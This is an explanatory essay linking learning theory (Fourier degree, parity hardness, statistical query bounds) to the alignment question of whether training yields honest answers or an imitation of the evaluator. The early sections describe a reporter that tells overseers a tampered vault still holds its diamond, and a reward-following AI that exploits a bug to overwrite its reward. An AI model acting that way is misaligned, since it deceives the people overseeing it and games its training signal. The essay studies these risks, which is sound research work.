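# Is Honesty Hard to Learn in the Way Parity Functions Are?

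## What does it mean to ask whether honesty is like a parity function?

Developers often train an AI system to answer questions by giving it questions paired with answers that people are confident about. This may produce a system that answers honestly, or one that outputs whatever the people checking its answers would accept. The two behave alike on the training questions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, don't yet know which one this training tends to produce.

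Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a learning procedure can find and what resources it needs. A standard example is the parity function, which takes one line to write down but can take an enormous amount of computation to find by gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Honesty may likewise be simple to state but hard to reach by training, while repeating what the checker already believes is easy. No known study has measured whether this is so. For now the comparison is an analogy, and stating it precisely requires definitions from both fields.

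### The intended policy and the imitation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the problem in 2021 in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers train a system to do some task, such as making money for its owner, and also to answer a wide range of questions about the world. For the question training, they use only examples that humans can answer reliably. They hope the system will then use everything it has worked out to answer questions that no human could. For example, if it bought a stock because it expected a merger, it should say so when asked.

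Christiano called this hoped-for behaviour the intended policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and the intended policy answers questions honestly, to the best of the system's knowledge. The alternative is a policy that predicts how a human would answer and outputs the prediction. Developers could score answers on something other than their match with human answers, but a policy could then produce whatever answers score well on the new measure. Christiano therefore used a broader term, the instrumental policy, for any policy that answers well only because good answers score well in training. Every instrumental policy is a form of imitation, because it outputs what the evaluator (whoever or whatever scores the answers) would say or approve.

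Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which the two policies can give different answers. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that people who see the footage and the list of actions can understand everything that happened. When the diamond is in place, the label is "yes". A reporter that follows the intended policy answers "yes" because the predictor's model of the room has a diamond on the pedestal, while an imitating reporter answers "yes" because a person watching the footage would. When a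 thief walks off with the diamond in plain view, both answer "no".

Later a stronger AI operates the vault and chooses a plan too complicated for people to follow. The plan ends with a tampered camera that shows a diamond on an empty pedestal. The predictor forecasts that picture correctly because it accounts for the tampering, so its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. The intended policy translates this into terms a human can understand and answers "no". The imitation works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers "yes".

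Christiano and colleagues call the two reporters the direct translator and the human simulator. If the people who label the training scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator has an advantage because it copies the mistake. If they make none, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training and get the same scores, so the scores don't determine which one the developers end up with.

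### Reward-following

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem about actions. Nobody gives the system a correct answer. Instead, it tries something, a grader returns a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The counterpart of the imitation is reward-following, or choosing actions because of the score they are likely to earn in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, describes the classic case as an AI that chooses whatever leads to higher reward on the current episode, which is a set of actions that share a reward. Such an AI does what its designers want as long as the grader rewards only that, but if it finds a bug that lets it overwrite its own reward, it exploits it.

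According to Redwood Research, reward-following is one of several motivations that would score about equally well in training, so which one emerges must depend on their other properties. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, and Fourier degree, defined below, is one way to make "simple" precise. In an earlier account of how training selects behaviour, Redwood Research also warned that calling a system reward-seeking only models its inputs and outputs, and doesn't imply that anything inside it resembles a motivation. Fourier analysis is limited in the same way, since it describes the function a system computes without describing the mechanism that computes it.

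### Gradient descent

A neural network calculates its output from its input and from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from some setting of the parameters, often a random one. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way,

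new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient,

and then repeats the calculation on fresh examples, often many thousands of times. The procedure never surveys the possible functions in order to pick the best. It follows the local slope from wherever it stands, and a function that fits the data perfectly may lie where no slope leads. When two functions fit equally well, the loss cannot separate them, and the outcome depends on the starting point, the design of the network and the route that the steps happen to take. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, lists among the field's organising questions what implicit preference the algorithm imposes. The conjecture about honesty proposes an answer to that question for one particular pair of functions.

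### Products of inputs and the Fourier expansion

Let f be a function that takes n inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each equal to +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. An input might represent whether some cable in the vault is intact, and the output might be the reporter's "yes" or "no".

The product of any set of the inputs is also +1 or −1. It is −1 exactly when an odd number of the chosen inputs are −1, so mathematicians call it a parity function. There are 2ⁿ parity functions of n inputs. For three inputs, the eight are: the constant 1 (the product of no inputs), x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃. A parity function is sparse if the chosen set is small compared with n.

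Every other function is a mixture of these. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the standard textbook, proves that one can write any function of such inputs as a weighted sum of products, and in only one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · (product of the inputs in S),

where S runs over all sets of inputs. The sum is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. To find a coefficient, multiply f by the product in question and average over all 2ⁿ possible inputs. Both factors are +1 or −1, so the average is simply the share of inputs on which f agrees with the product, minus the share on which it disagrees. A coefficient of 1 means that f *is* the product. If the coefficient is 0, the product is of no help in guessing f.

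The squares of the coefficients always sum to 1, which is called Parseval's identity. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (Filmus, 2025) derives it from two facts. First, any product other than the constant averages to 0 over all inputs, because each input is +1 as often as −1. Second, when we multiply two different products, the inputs they share square to 1 and drop out, leaving another non-constant product. If we square both sides of f's expansion and average over all inputs, the left side is 1, because f is always +1 or −1. On the right, every term that mixes two different products averages to 0, leaving the sum of the squared coefficients.

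The squared coefficients of each function therefore add up to 1 across the 2ⁿ products. The squared coefficient on a product is called the function's weight on that product (this is unrelated to the "weights" of a neural network, which are its parameters). In a later edition of the textbook, O'Donnell (2021) groups this weight by the number of inputs in each product. The weight at degree k is the sum of the squared coefficients on all products of k inputs. The degree of the function is the number of inputs in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient.

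### The majority and the parity of three bits

The majority of three bits returns whichever value occurs more often among x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its Fourier expansion is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

The parity of three bits is x₁x₂x₃, which is already in expanded form. Both functions depend only on how many of the three bits are −1, so four cases cover all eight inputs.

| Inputs equal to −1 | Number of such cases | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Parity: x₁x₂x₃ | Majority: (sum − parity) / 2 |
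|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| one | 3 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| two | 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| three | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Each coefficient of the majority is the fraction of cases where it agrees with the corresponding product of inputs, minus the fraction where it disagrees. The majority equals x₁ in six of the eight cases and differs only when x₂ and x₃ both differ from x₁. The coefficient on x₁ is therefore 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient. The majority agrees with the full product x₁x₂x₃ only in the two cases where all three inputs are equal, so that coefficient is 2/8 − 6/8 = −1/2. The constant and the products of two inputs have coefficient 0 because reversing all three inputs reverses the majority but leaves these terms unchanged, so agreements and disagreements cancel. Squaring the four nonzero coefficients gives weights of 1/4 each. The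 majority therefore has three quarters of its weight on single inputs, at degree 1, and one quarter at degree 3, while the parity has all its weight at degree 3.

Both functions therefore have degree 3, so degree alone doesn't distinguish them. Degree can be much more misleading than this. *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Bun (2022), gives the example of the logical AND, which returns one value when all its inputs are "true" and the other value otherwise. With ten inputs, it has degree 10, the highest possible, but it is easy to approximate because it differs from a constant function on only one of the 1,024 possible input combinations. Less than half a percent of its weight lies above degree 0.

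Weight does not have this defect because, as Bun proves, a function's weight above degree d equals the average squared error of the best approximation that uses only products of d or fewer inputs. Dropping the last term from the majority leaves (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2, which has an average squared error of 1/4 and still has the correct sign in all eight cases. For the parity, the best approximation from products of one or two inputs is the constant 0, and the error is 1. A learner that looks at the inputs singly or in pairs can therefore approximate the majority well but learns nothing about the parity, which is roughly why parity is hard for gradient descent.

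The same difference shows up when one input changes. Flipping one input of the parity always flips the output, while flipping one input of the majority flips it half the time. Filmus shows that the sum of these probabilities over the inputs equals the average size of the products in the expansion, with each product counted in proportion to its weight. The sum is 3 for the parity and 1.5 for the majority. So if a function has most of its weight on large products, its output often changes when a single input does.

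### The conjecture

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and n inputs, each +1 or −1, describe each situation in which it might come up. The intended policy and the imitation are then functions of the same inputs that agree on every situation in the training data. The conjecture is that gradient descent finds the imitation because the imitation is low-degree and the intended policy is high-degree. Because of examples like AND, "high-degree" has to mean that much of a function's weight is on large products, and "low-degree" that little of it is.

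The extreme form of the conjecture, in which all the weight of the intended policy lies above some degree and all the weight of the imitation lies at or below it, is almost certainly false. No product would then appear in both expansions, so by the formulas in O'Donnell the two functions would agree on exactly half of all inputs. An evaluator who judges most situations correctly agrees with the honest answer far more often than that. A weaker form can be true, in which the intended policy has substantially more of its weight at high degree than the imitation has. Even this depends on the encoding and on treating all 2ⁿ inputs as equally common, although some real questions come up more often than others.

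The conjecture makes three claims, one about the intended policy, one about the imitation and one about training, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

The claim about the intended policy is that honest answers behave like a parity function, in that they depend on many inputs jointly and often change when a single input changes. A function can have this property and still be easy to state. "Multiply the three inputs" is a short instruction, but it describes a function with all its weight at the top degree. We therefore can't infer whether honesty is high-degree from the length of its definition or of the program needed to compute it.

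The claim about the imitation is that an evaluator's verdict resembles a vote among visible signs. For example, a person sees that the camera shows a diamond, the alarm is quiet and the door is shut, and says "yes". If people judged that way, a few small products would capture most of the weight, as they do for the majority function. But the imitation has to reproduce the evaluator's verdicts even when the evaluator carefully cross-checks the signs against one another, and those verdicts are not obviously low-degree.

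The claim about training is that when functions of different degree fit the same data, gradient descent arrives at the one with less weight on large products. This claim does not involve honesty or evaluators, and researchers can test it on small networks, with functions whose expansions they know exactly. If honest answers turned out to be the lower-degree ones, the same tendency would favour them. The pessimistic conclusion does not depend on this claim, because Christiano's reasons for fearing the imitation, which concern labelling mistakes and the extra machinery that honest translation may require, would stand even if degree had no effect on what networks learn.

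## Why can a parity function be short to write down and still hard to learn?

Suppose every input consists of 100 bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is always the product of the same ten of them. A learner sees inputs with their labels and has to work out which ten bits matter. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits from 100. Since 2⁴⁴ is slightly more than that, 44 binary digits are enough to give every set its own number. Those digits and the instruction to multiply describe the function completely.

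A small neural network can also compute the function. The product depends only on how many of the ten bits are −1, and therefore only on their sum, which has eleven possible values. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) use this fact in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* to build a network that computes the parity of any k inputs exactly with k + 1 hidden units, so eleven are enough here. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

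The learner doesn't need much data either. The parity of a wrong set matches the labels only half the time, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 64 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one in a million, but finding the one set that fits is still hard.

### Solving for the hidden set with linear algebra

Testing 17 trillion sets one at a time would be slow, but there is a much faster method. Write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1. Multiplying signs then becomes adding bits, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. An example with bits v₁, …, v₁₀₀ and label y gives the equation

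s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s₁₀₀v₁₀₀ = y.

For example, suppose the three-bit inputs 110 and 011 have label 1, and 111 has label 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label is the parity of the first and third bits.

With 100 unknowns, the learner needs 100 independent equations. Some random examples may be redundant, but the chance that 120 of them won't be enough is below one in a million. Solving the equations takes on the order of 100³, or a million, elementary operations, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

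This method requires every label to be correct, because a single wrong label puts a false equation into the system and the elimination spreads the error. Parity is much harder to learn when labels are noisy. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), researchers believe that with even a little label noise, any algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k to find k relevant bits among n. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on this belief. When the relevant set can be of any size, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which Zhao cites, learns noisy parity in subexponential time, which is faster than brute force but still slow. So the gap between gradient descent and other algorithms is largest when the labels contain no errors.

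### The gradient barely depends on which set is the right one

A person can't find the ten bits by swapping one bit of a guess at a time and keeping the swaps that improve its predictions, because accuracy stays at 50 percent until the whole set is correct. Parities on different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with nine correct bits and one wrong bit is no more accurate than a guess with no correct bits.

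Gradient descent never tests sets one by one, but it runs into the same difficulty. Take a network f with a parameter w, and let the loss on an example be ½(f(x) − y)². The derivative of the average loss with respect to w is

average of f(x)h(x) − average of y·h(x),

where h(x) is the rate at which the network's output on x changes as w increases. The first average doesn't involve the labels. Everything that the gradient reveals about the hidden set is in the second average, and because y is the parity of the hidden set, that average is the Fourier coefficient of h on that set.

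Parseval's identity limits how large this coefficient can typically be. For any function h, the squared coefficients over all possible sets add up to the average of h². If that average is 1, the squared coefficients for the 17 trillion sets of ten bits add up to at most 1, so a typical coefficient is no larger than 1/√(1.7 × 10¹³), or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. For almost any hidden set, the average gradient is therefore nearly the same as it would be if the labels were coin flips.

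In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of about 1/√B. Reducing that error to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ takes a batch of about 17 trillion examples, as many as there are candidate sets. With much smaller batches, the random error in each step swamps the hidden set's contribution, although that contribution can still add up over very many steps.

In one case, Barak and colleagues analyze a single ReLU whose weights all start at 1, with a loss that rewards correlation between output and label. The gradient on the weight of bit i is a Fourier coefficient of the majority function, which tests whether the sum of the bits is at least 0. If bit i is relevant, it cancels against its own appearance in the label, leaving the coefficient on the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, it joins the product of the relevant bits, giving a coefficient on k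 + 1 bits. The coefficient on the smaller set is larger when k is small compared with n, so the relevant bits have slightly larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

With two relevant bits among five, the gradient has size 3/16 on a relevant bit and 1/16 on an irrelevant one, a difference that is easy to detect. With ten relevant bits among 101 (an odd number rules out ties), the standard formula for the majority's coefficients gives about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on a relevant bit and 5 × 10⁻⁹ on an irrelevant one. Telling these apart at the first step takes hundreds of trillions of examples.

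### The statistical query bound

The computer scientist Michael Kearns generalised this argument in 1998 to all learners that work from noisy averages. Such a learner, called a statistical query learner, submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the average loss fits this description. At each step it makes one query per parameter, where φ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

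To see why parities are hard for such a learner, suppose an opponent answers each query, whenever the tolerance allows, with the average that φ would have if the labels were random. This answer is outside the tolerance only for hidden sets whose coefficient is larger than τ. The squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so there are fewer than 1/τ² such sets, and these are the only candidates the answer eliminates. Narrowing M candidates down to one therefore takes at least about Mτ² queries.

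If the hidden set contains ten of 100 bits, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query eliminates fewer than 10,000 of them, so the learner needs at least 1.7 billion queries. A tolerance of 0.001 lowers this minimum to 17 million. For k hidden bits among n, Barak and colleagues give a lower bound of order nᵏ queries when k and the tolerance are constant. Zhao states that if the hidden set can be any of the 2ⁿ subsets, the learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

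These bounds alone don't put the ten-bit problem out of reach. A network with a million parameters asks a million queries per step and would get to 1.7 billion in under 2,000 steps. But its queries are a poor selection, because many of its units compute nearly the same thing. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure this redundancy by a network's effective width, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all its hidden units. They study an idealised two-layer network whose first layer cannot change as long as every gradient it receives is zero. For a parity of k bits among D, they find that

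effective width × number of fresh examples ≈ Dᵏ⁻¹,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k, at the point where the hidden set becomes visible in the gradients. A network with half the effective width needs twice as many examples. Once the relevant bits are known, a width proportional to k is enough to represent the function, so discovering a parity can take a far more varied network than computing it.

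### Training time in experiments

Ordinary neural networks can learn small parity problems. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on problems with n = 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They also varied the batch size, the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew like n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical query limit.

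The largest of these problems, four bits among 30, has 27,405 candidate sets. A problem with ten bits among 100 has about 630 million times as many. Barak and colleagues also found that the exponent increased as n grew, so extrapolating from the small problems would probably be too optimistic.

In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then suddenly dropped. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have under random search, which would otherwise produce the same pattern. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw. Barak and colleagues conclude that the network makes steady progress throughout the plateau by slowly increasing its weights on the relevant bits. For a simplified network, they prove that nearly all the training time passes before the error falls below 49 percent. A flat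 loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing.

Parity can be hard to learn even when gradient descent has no local minima (parameter settings that no small change improves) to get stuck in, so local minima are not a general explanation for slow training. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) describe models like this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. The models, called tree tensor networks, combine the inputs step by step along the branches of a tree and can represent every parity. From any setting that is not yet optimal, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases.

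The path can start out almost perfectly flat. Near a half-learned solution to the parity of n inputs, the loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. With 100 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by about 10⁻⁵⁰. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets create similar plateaus. Their theorems don't cover standard networks, some of which do have bad local minima.

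### Hardness for a single parity

The query bound applies to a class of possible targets. It implies that any given learner fails on some of the 17 trillion parities, but not that it fails on a particular one. If the developers knew the ten bits, they could start the network at the solution. For the parity of all 100 bits, there is only one candidate set, so the bound places no limit on learning it.

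Yet standard networks have trouble learning the parity of all the inputs too. Shoshani and Shamir explain this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose starting weights come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The gradient again depends on a Fourier coefficient of a majority vote, but now each input's vote has a random weight. They prove that the average square of such a coefficient is below 6e^(−k/4), where k is the number of relevant bits. They also add random noise to each training step, which outweighs gradients this small, so the parameters drift at random. The network's correlation with the parity stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of steps or another quantity, such as the network's size, is exponentially large in k.

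The theorem applies only if k is at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the size of the network and the number of steps, so it doesn't cover a parity of ten bits. Shoshani and Shamir point out that any result about one fixed target also has to specify the learner, since a learner that always outputs that target succeeds trivially.

### Starting weights

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, show that whether a network learns a parity can depend on how its starting weights are chosen. They train a two-layer ReLU network on the parity of all d inputs. If each starting weight in the first layer is +1 or −1 at random, gradient descent learns the function perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in d. With one version of their loss, a single step is enough. If the weights are Gaussian instead, a network of polynomial size does no better than chance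 after polynomially many steps.

If a hidden unit's initial weights wᵢ are all +1 or −1, its weighted sum determines the parity of its d inputs before any training. When m of the products wᵢxᵢ are −1, the weighted sum is d − 2m, and the product of all the inputs is (−1)ᵐ times the product of the weights. Training therefore only has to combine the units correctly. This relation fails for Gaussian weights because the weighted sum no longer depends only on m.

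The result also holds for parities that leave out a fixed number of inputs, although the network has to be larger. For the full parity, it still holds when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1/d is added to the ±1 weights, but large noise prevents learning. Abbe and colleagues regard the success of the ±1 weights as a special case. These weights help little with learning a parity of ten bits among 100, where most of each unit's weighted sum comes from irrelevant inputs.

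How hard a parity function is to learn also depends on the network's architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer receives input from the whole previous layer. The networks had to learn the parity of a random half of the inputs, and in some experiments the labels were noisy. The transformers handled noise better but struggled more with large parities, while the MLPs improved steadily with more data.

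Training a transformer on more distinct examples for the same number of steps could lower its final accuracy. Its accuracy on the training data was also low, so it was learning more slowly, not overfitting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

### Small batches and precise arithmetic

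Some forms of gradient descent can learn parities, although people sometimes summarise the query bound as saying that none can. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that what gradient descent can learn depends on how the batch size b compares with the rounding error ρ in the gradients. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a suitably designed network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including the one that learns parities by solving linear equations. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner.

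The average of a yes-or-no quantity over 1,000 examples is a multiple of 1/1,000. If the computer stores this average precisely enough, the exact count can be recovered from it, including whether the count is odd or even. A less precise average loses that information, and a statistical query learner's tolerance has the same effect. For batches of 1,000, the condition requires ρ to be below 1/8,000, which takes about 13 binary digits. That is not especially demanding, since ordinary single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits.

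The hard part is arranging the network's structure and starting weights so that the gradient updates carry out the steps of another algorithm. Nobody would expect a standard network to start out that way, and Shoshani and Shamir call such designs contrived. These designs disprove a universal impossibility claim, but they give no reason to expect ordinary training to discover linear algebra by itself.

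### Uneven inputs

The calculations so far assume that each bit is +1 half the time, independently of the others. If the bits are still independent but each is +1 three quarters of the time, so that its average is 1/2, then each relevant bit on its own is correlated with the label. The average of their product minus the product of their averages is (1/2)⁹ − (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.0015, while for an irrelevant bit the difference is exactly 0. Several million examples are enough to identify the ten relevant bits one at a time, and adding more irrelevant bits hardly changes the number of examples needed.

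Mixing two kinds of input can have the same effect. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) train on an even mixture of two distributions defined using the set of relevant bits, so the inputs contain clues about which bits are relevant. In their proof, the first gradient step leaves each irrelevant bit with a weight that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The network can then learn a parity that would be hard to find from uniform inputs.

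The hardness results for parity assume uniform, independent inputs. Real inputs are rarely like that, and they may contain clues that make a function easier to learn. The results therefore carry over to a realistic task only if its inputs also lack such clues, and someone has to check that for each task.

### Staircases and the leap

A high-degree term is much easier to learn if the target also contains smaller terms that lead up to it. Consider

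x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a number between −3 and 3 instead of a yes or no. Its first term is a single bit, so the gradient identifies x₁ immediately. Once the network relies on x₁, it only needs to find one more bit to learn x₁x₂, and then one more to learn x₁x₂x₃. Researchers call such a target a staircase. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler terms to learn first, so the network has to find all three bits at once.

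*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) turns this idea into a measure called the leap. Suppose the products in the target's Fourier expansion are listed in some order. Each product adds some number of bits that haven't appeared earlier in the list, and the largest of these numbers is the ordering's biggest jump. The leap is the smallest biggest jump over all orderings. The staircase above has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. The majority of three bits also has leap 1, because its expansion contains each bit on its own, so the triple product adds no new bits when it is listed last. The leap therefore distinguishes the majority of three bits from their parity, although both have degree 3.

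They conjecture that if a target with leap L depends on a fixed number of its d inputs, a standard network learns it in about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1. The predicted step counts for three targets with d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Target | Degree | Leap | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 5 | 10⁸ |
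| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 1 | 100 |

The absolute numbers mean little, since the omitted constants could be large when ten bits are relevant. But the conjecture's estimates for the three targets differ by many orders of magnitude, even though all three have degree 10.

In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units. The target was the sum of four terms: the products of the first one, five, nine and fourteen bits. The network learned the terms in that order, and its error plateaued before each drop. The researchers proved a version of the conjecture only for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network and a modified training procedure. For inputs of +1 and −1, the conjecture must also exclude some exceptional choices of coefficients, because some leap-1 targets are known to be harder than it predicts.

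### Supervised intermediate steps

A staircase contains its own smaller steps, but developers can also supply such steps by labelling partial results. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) consider the parity of an unknown half of d bits. They pair up the relevant bits and label the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn to produce these labels in order to any desired accuracy, with a number of updates that grows polynomially with d.

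Suppose a parity function depends on ten of 100 bits, and a network learns it as a running product. The first step multiplies two relevant bits, and each of the next eight multiplies the result by one more. At each step, the network has to find the right pair among the 100 inputs and the results so far, out of at most 5,778 pairs. The nine searches cover about 48,000 candidate pairs in total, while a search for all ten bits at once would cover 17 trillion candidate sets.

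Errors in early steps carry over to later ones, but Wies and colleagues prove that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured when the earlier results are correct. If each of nine steps fails once in 1,000 cases, the final answer is wrong in at most nine cases in 1,000.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results before its answer (chain of thought). If the relevant set grows in proportion to the input and the labels cover only the final answer, polynomially many gradient queries aren't enough, even with a finite set of training examples. In that proof, an opponent can again choose tiny errors in the gradients. If the loss covers every intermediate step and the network receives the correct earlier results during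 training, a single gradient update is enough. If the network has to continue from its own earlier results, it still learns in a logarithmic number of updates, provided the training includes extra data for checking the steps.

Their transformer starts with a considerable advantage, because its final layer already multiplies any two bits it receives and training only has to find which two to send there. The supervision is also very informative, because writing the correct intermediate labels requires knowing the hidden set.

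When every bit counts, the learner has no hidden set to find and only has to discover the procedure. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string when the training data include the correct intermediate steps. It also gives a method that needs no training on parity. A transformer trained to recognize whether a string switches between two letters an even number of times can compute a string's parity by applying that skill repeatedly to its own output.

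### What high degree predicts about learning

High degree predicts difficulty well for kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed formula and never learn new features. In their paper on the leap, Abbe and colleagues cite results showing that these methods need on the order of d^D features or examples to learn a target of fixed degree D that depends on a few unknown inputs. Lower-degree terms in the target don't help, so the same scaling applies to a staircase and a plain product of equal degree.

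Degree is a much weaker guide to difficulty for a neural network that learns its own features. High degree predicts slow learning when the target is a product of several unknown bits with no smaller terms to learn first, the inputs are nearly uniform, the labels give only the final answer, and the network starts from ordinary random weights. If one of these conditions fails, a target of the same degree may be easy to learn.

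With 100 bits, the number of sets to search grows with the degree up to 50 and then shrinks. There are 17 trillion sets of ten bits and about 10²⁹ sets of 50, but only 100 sets of 99 and one set of 100. The query bound therefore gets stronger up to degree 50 and then weaker, until it disappears at degree 100. Standard networks with Gaussian starting weights still fail on large full parities, for the separate reason that Shoshani and Shamir found.

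A network can also be highly accurate on a high-degree function when little of the function's weight lies on large products. For example, it can score well on the logical AND of ten bits by always giving the same answer, so a good average score doesn't show that it has learned the high-degree part.

These results all concern how long it takes to find a function that the training labels uniquely determine. When two functions fit the labels equally well, which one a network learns may depend on minimum-degree bias, the tendency of some networks to learn the lower-degree function.

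## How far does the comparison between honesty and parity hold?

A parity function is uncorrelated with every function of lower degree, whereas honest answers usually match what a competent evaluator would say. Textbook facts about Fourier expansions show how much this difference limits the comparison. The calculations use the conjecture's simplified model of yes-or-no questions and don't measure any real AI system. No one is known to have published them for honesty.

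### What agreement with the evaluator implies

If the honest answer were the parity of ten inputs, an imitation of degree nine or less would match it in only half of all situations, for the same reason that rules out the extreme form of the conjecture. Developers who checked 200 random answers against independently established facts would find about 100 wrong, so they would not mistake the imitation for an honest system. The imitation that worries alignment researchers, however, passes checks like this one.

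More generally, let f be the intended policy, g an imitation of degree at most d, and e the share of situations on which they differ, with all situations equally common. The product f(x)g(x) is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so its average is 1 − 2e. By Plancherel's theorem, which O'Donnell proves as a generalisation of Parseval's identity, this average also equals the sum of f̂(S)ĝ(S) over all sets S. Let W be the weight of f at degree d or below. Then

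1 − 2e = Σ f̂(S)ĝ(S), over sets of at most d inputs, since g has no larger products

≤ √(Σ f̂(S)²) × √(Σ ĝ(S)²), over the same sets, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

= √W, since the squared coefficients of g add up to 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if we multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results, the total is at most the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares. If e is at most one half, squaring both sides gives W ≥ (1 − 2e)². So at most 4e(1 − e) of the weight of f can lie above degree d.

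| Situations on which the policies differ | Minimum weight of honesty at degree d or below | Maximum weight above degree d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 96% | 4% |
| 5% | 81% | 19% |
| 10% | 64% | 36% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

The majority function on three bits satisfies the bound. The single input x₁ is a degree-1 imitation of it that is wrong in a quarter of cases, so the bound requires at least 25% of the majority's weight to lie at degree 1 or below. The actual figure is 75%. The bound can also be exact. If the imitation always answers "yes" and is wrong a fraction e of the time, the honest policy averages 1 − 2e, and its weight at degree 0 is exactly (1 − 2e)².

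A careful evaluator's verdicts may not be low-degree, but a related limit holds for any imitation. The difference between two squared coefficients, f̂(S)² − ĝ(S)², equals (f̂(S) − ĝ(S)) × (f̂(S) + ĝ(S)). Over all sets, the squares of the first factor add up to 4e and the squares of the second to 4(1 − e). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute differences in weight therefore add up to at most 4√(e(1 − e)). Each policy has a total weight of 1, so any extra weight that honesty has above degree d is matched by an equal shortfall at or below d. The two policies' weights above degree d therefore differ by at most half that bound, or 2√(e(1 − e)).

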